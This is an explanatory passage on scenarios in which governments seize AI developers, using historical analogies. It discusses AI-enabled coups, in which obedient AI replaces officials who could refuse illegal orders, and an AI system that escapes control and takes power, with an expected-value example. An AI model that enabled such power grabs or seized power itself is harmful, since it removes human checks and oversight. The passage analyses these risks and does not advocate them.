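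Leaders have acted against powerful businesspeople, including Jack Ma, but a leader who fears a company's owner can replace the owner and leave the company running. In October 2003 Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, who had been financing opposition parties. The state then sent Yukos enormous tax bills and auctioned its main production business, which soon belonged to the state oil company Rosneft and kept producing oil. If a government took over an AI developer in the same way, training could continue under managers the government trusted.

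A leader may also want the system for personal use. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler now needs. People can refuse an illegal order, but a ruler might be able to build AI systems that would obey it.

The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards taking over AI developers: a model whose dangerous abilities are widely recognised, a major training run that officials learned about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. It predicts gradual steps, starting with compulsory reporting, then government permission for training, then classified work inside the companies. The developers would probably remain private, like defence contractors. An outright takeover would raise questions about compensation and constitutional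 law. President Truman seized American steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later.

China's leaders face fewer legal obstacles, but a nationalised developer might lose its best researchers and fall behind. The Cairo Review therefore expects Beijing to steer its companies before it considers seizing them.

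Seizing the system does not protect a leader if the system is the threat and nobody can control it. The leader would then have a strong personal reason to stop it, but only after accepting that control was unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader values a controllable system at 100, losing power to it at −1,000, and stopping it at 0. Seizing the system is better than stopping it if the chance of controlling it exceeds about 91%. A leader who believed the chance was 95%, when it was really 80%, would calculate an expected gain of 45 from seizing the system, but the true expected value would be a loss of 120. Advisers who knew the chance was lower might not say so, just as Chinese officials were slow to report the damage from the crackdown.
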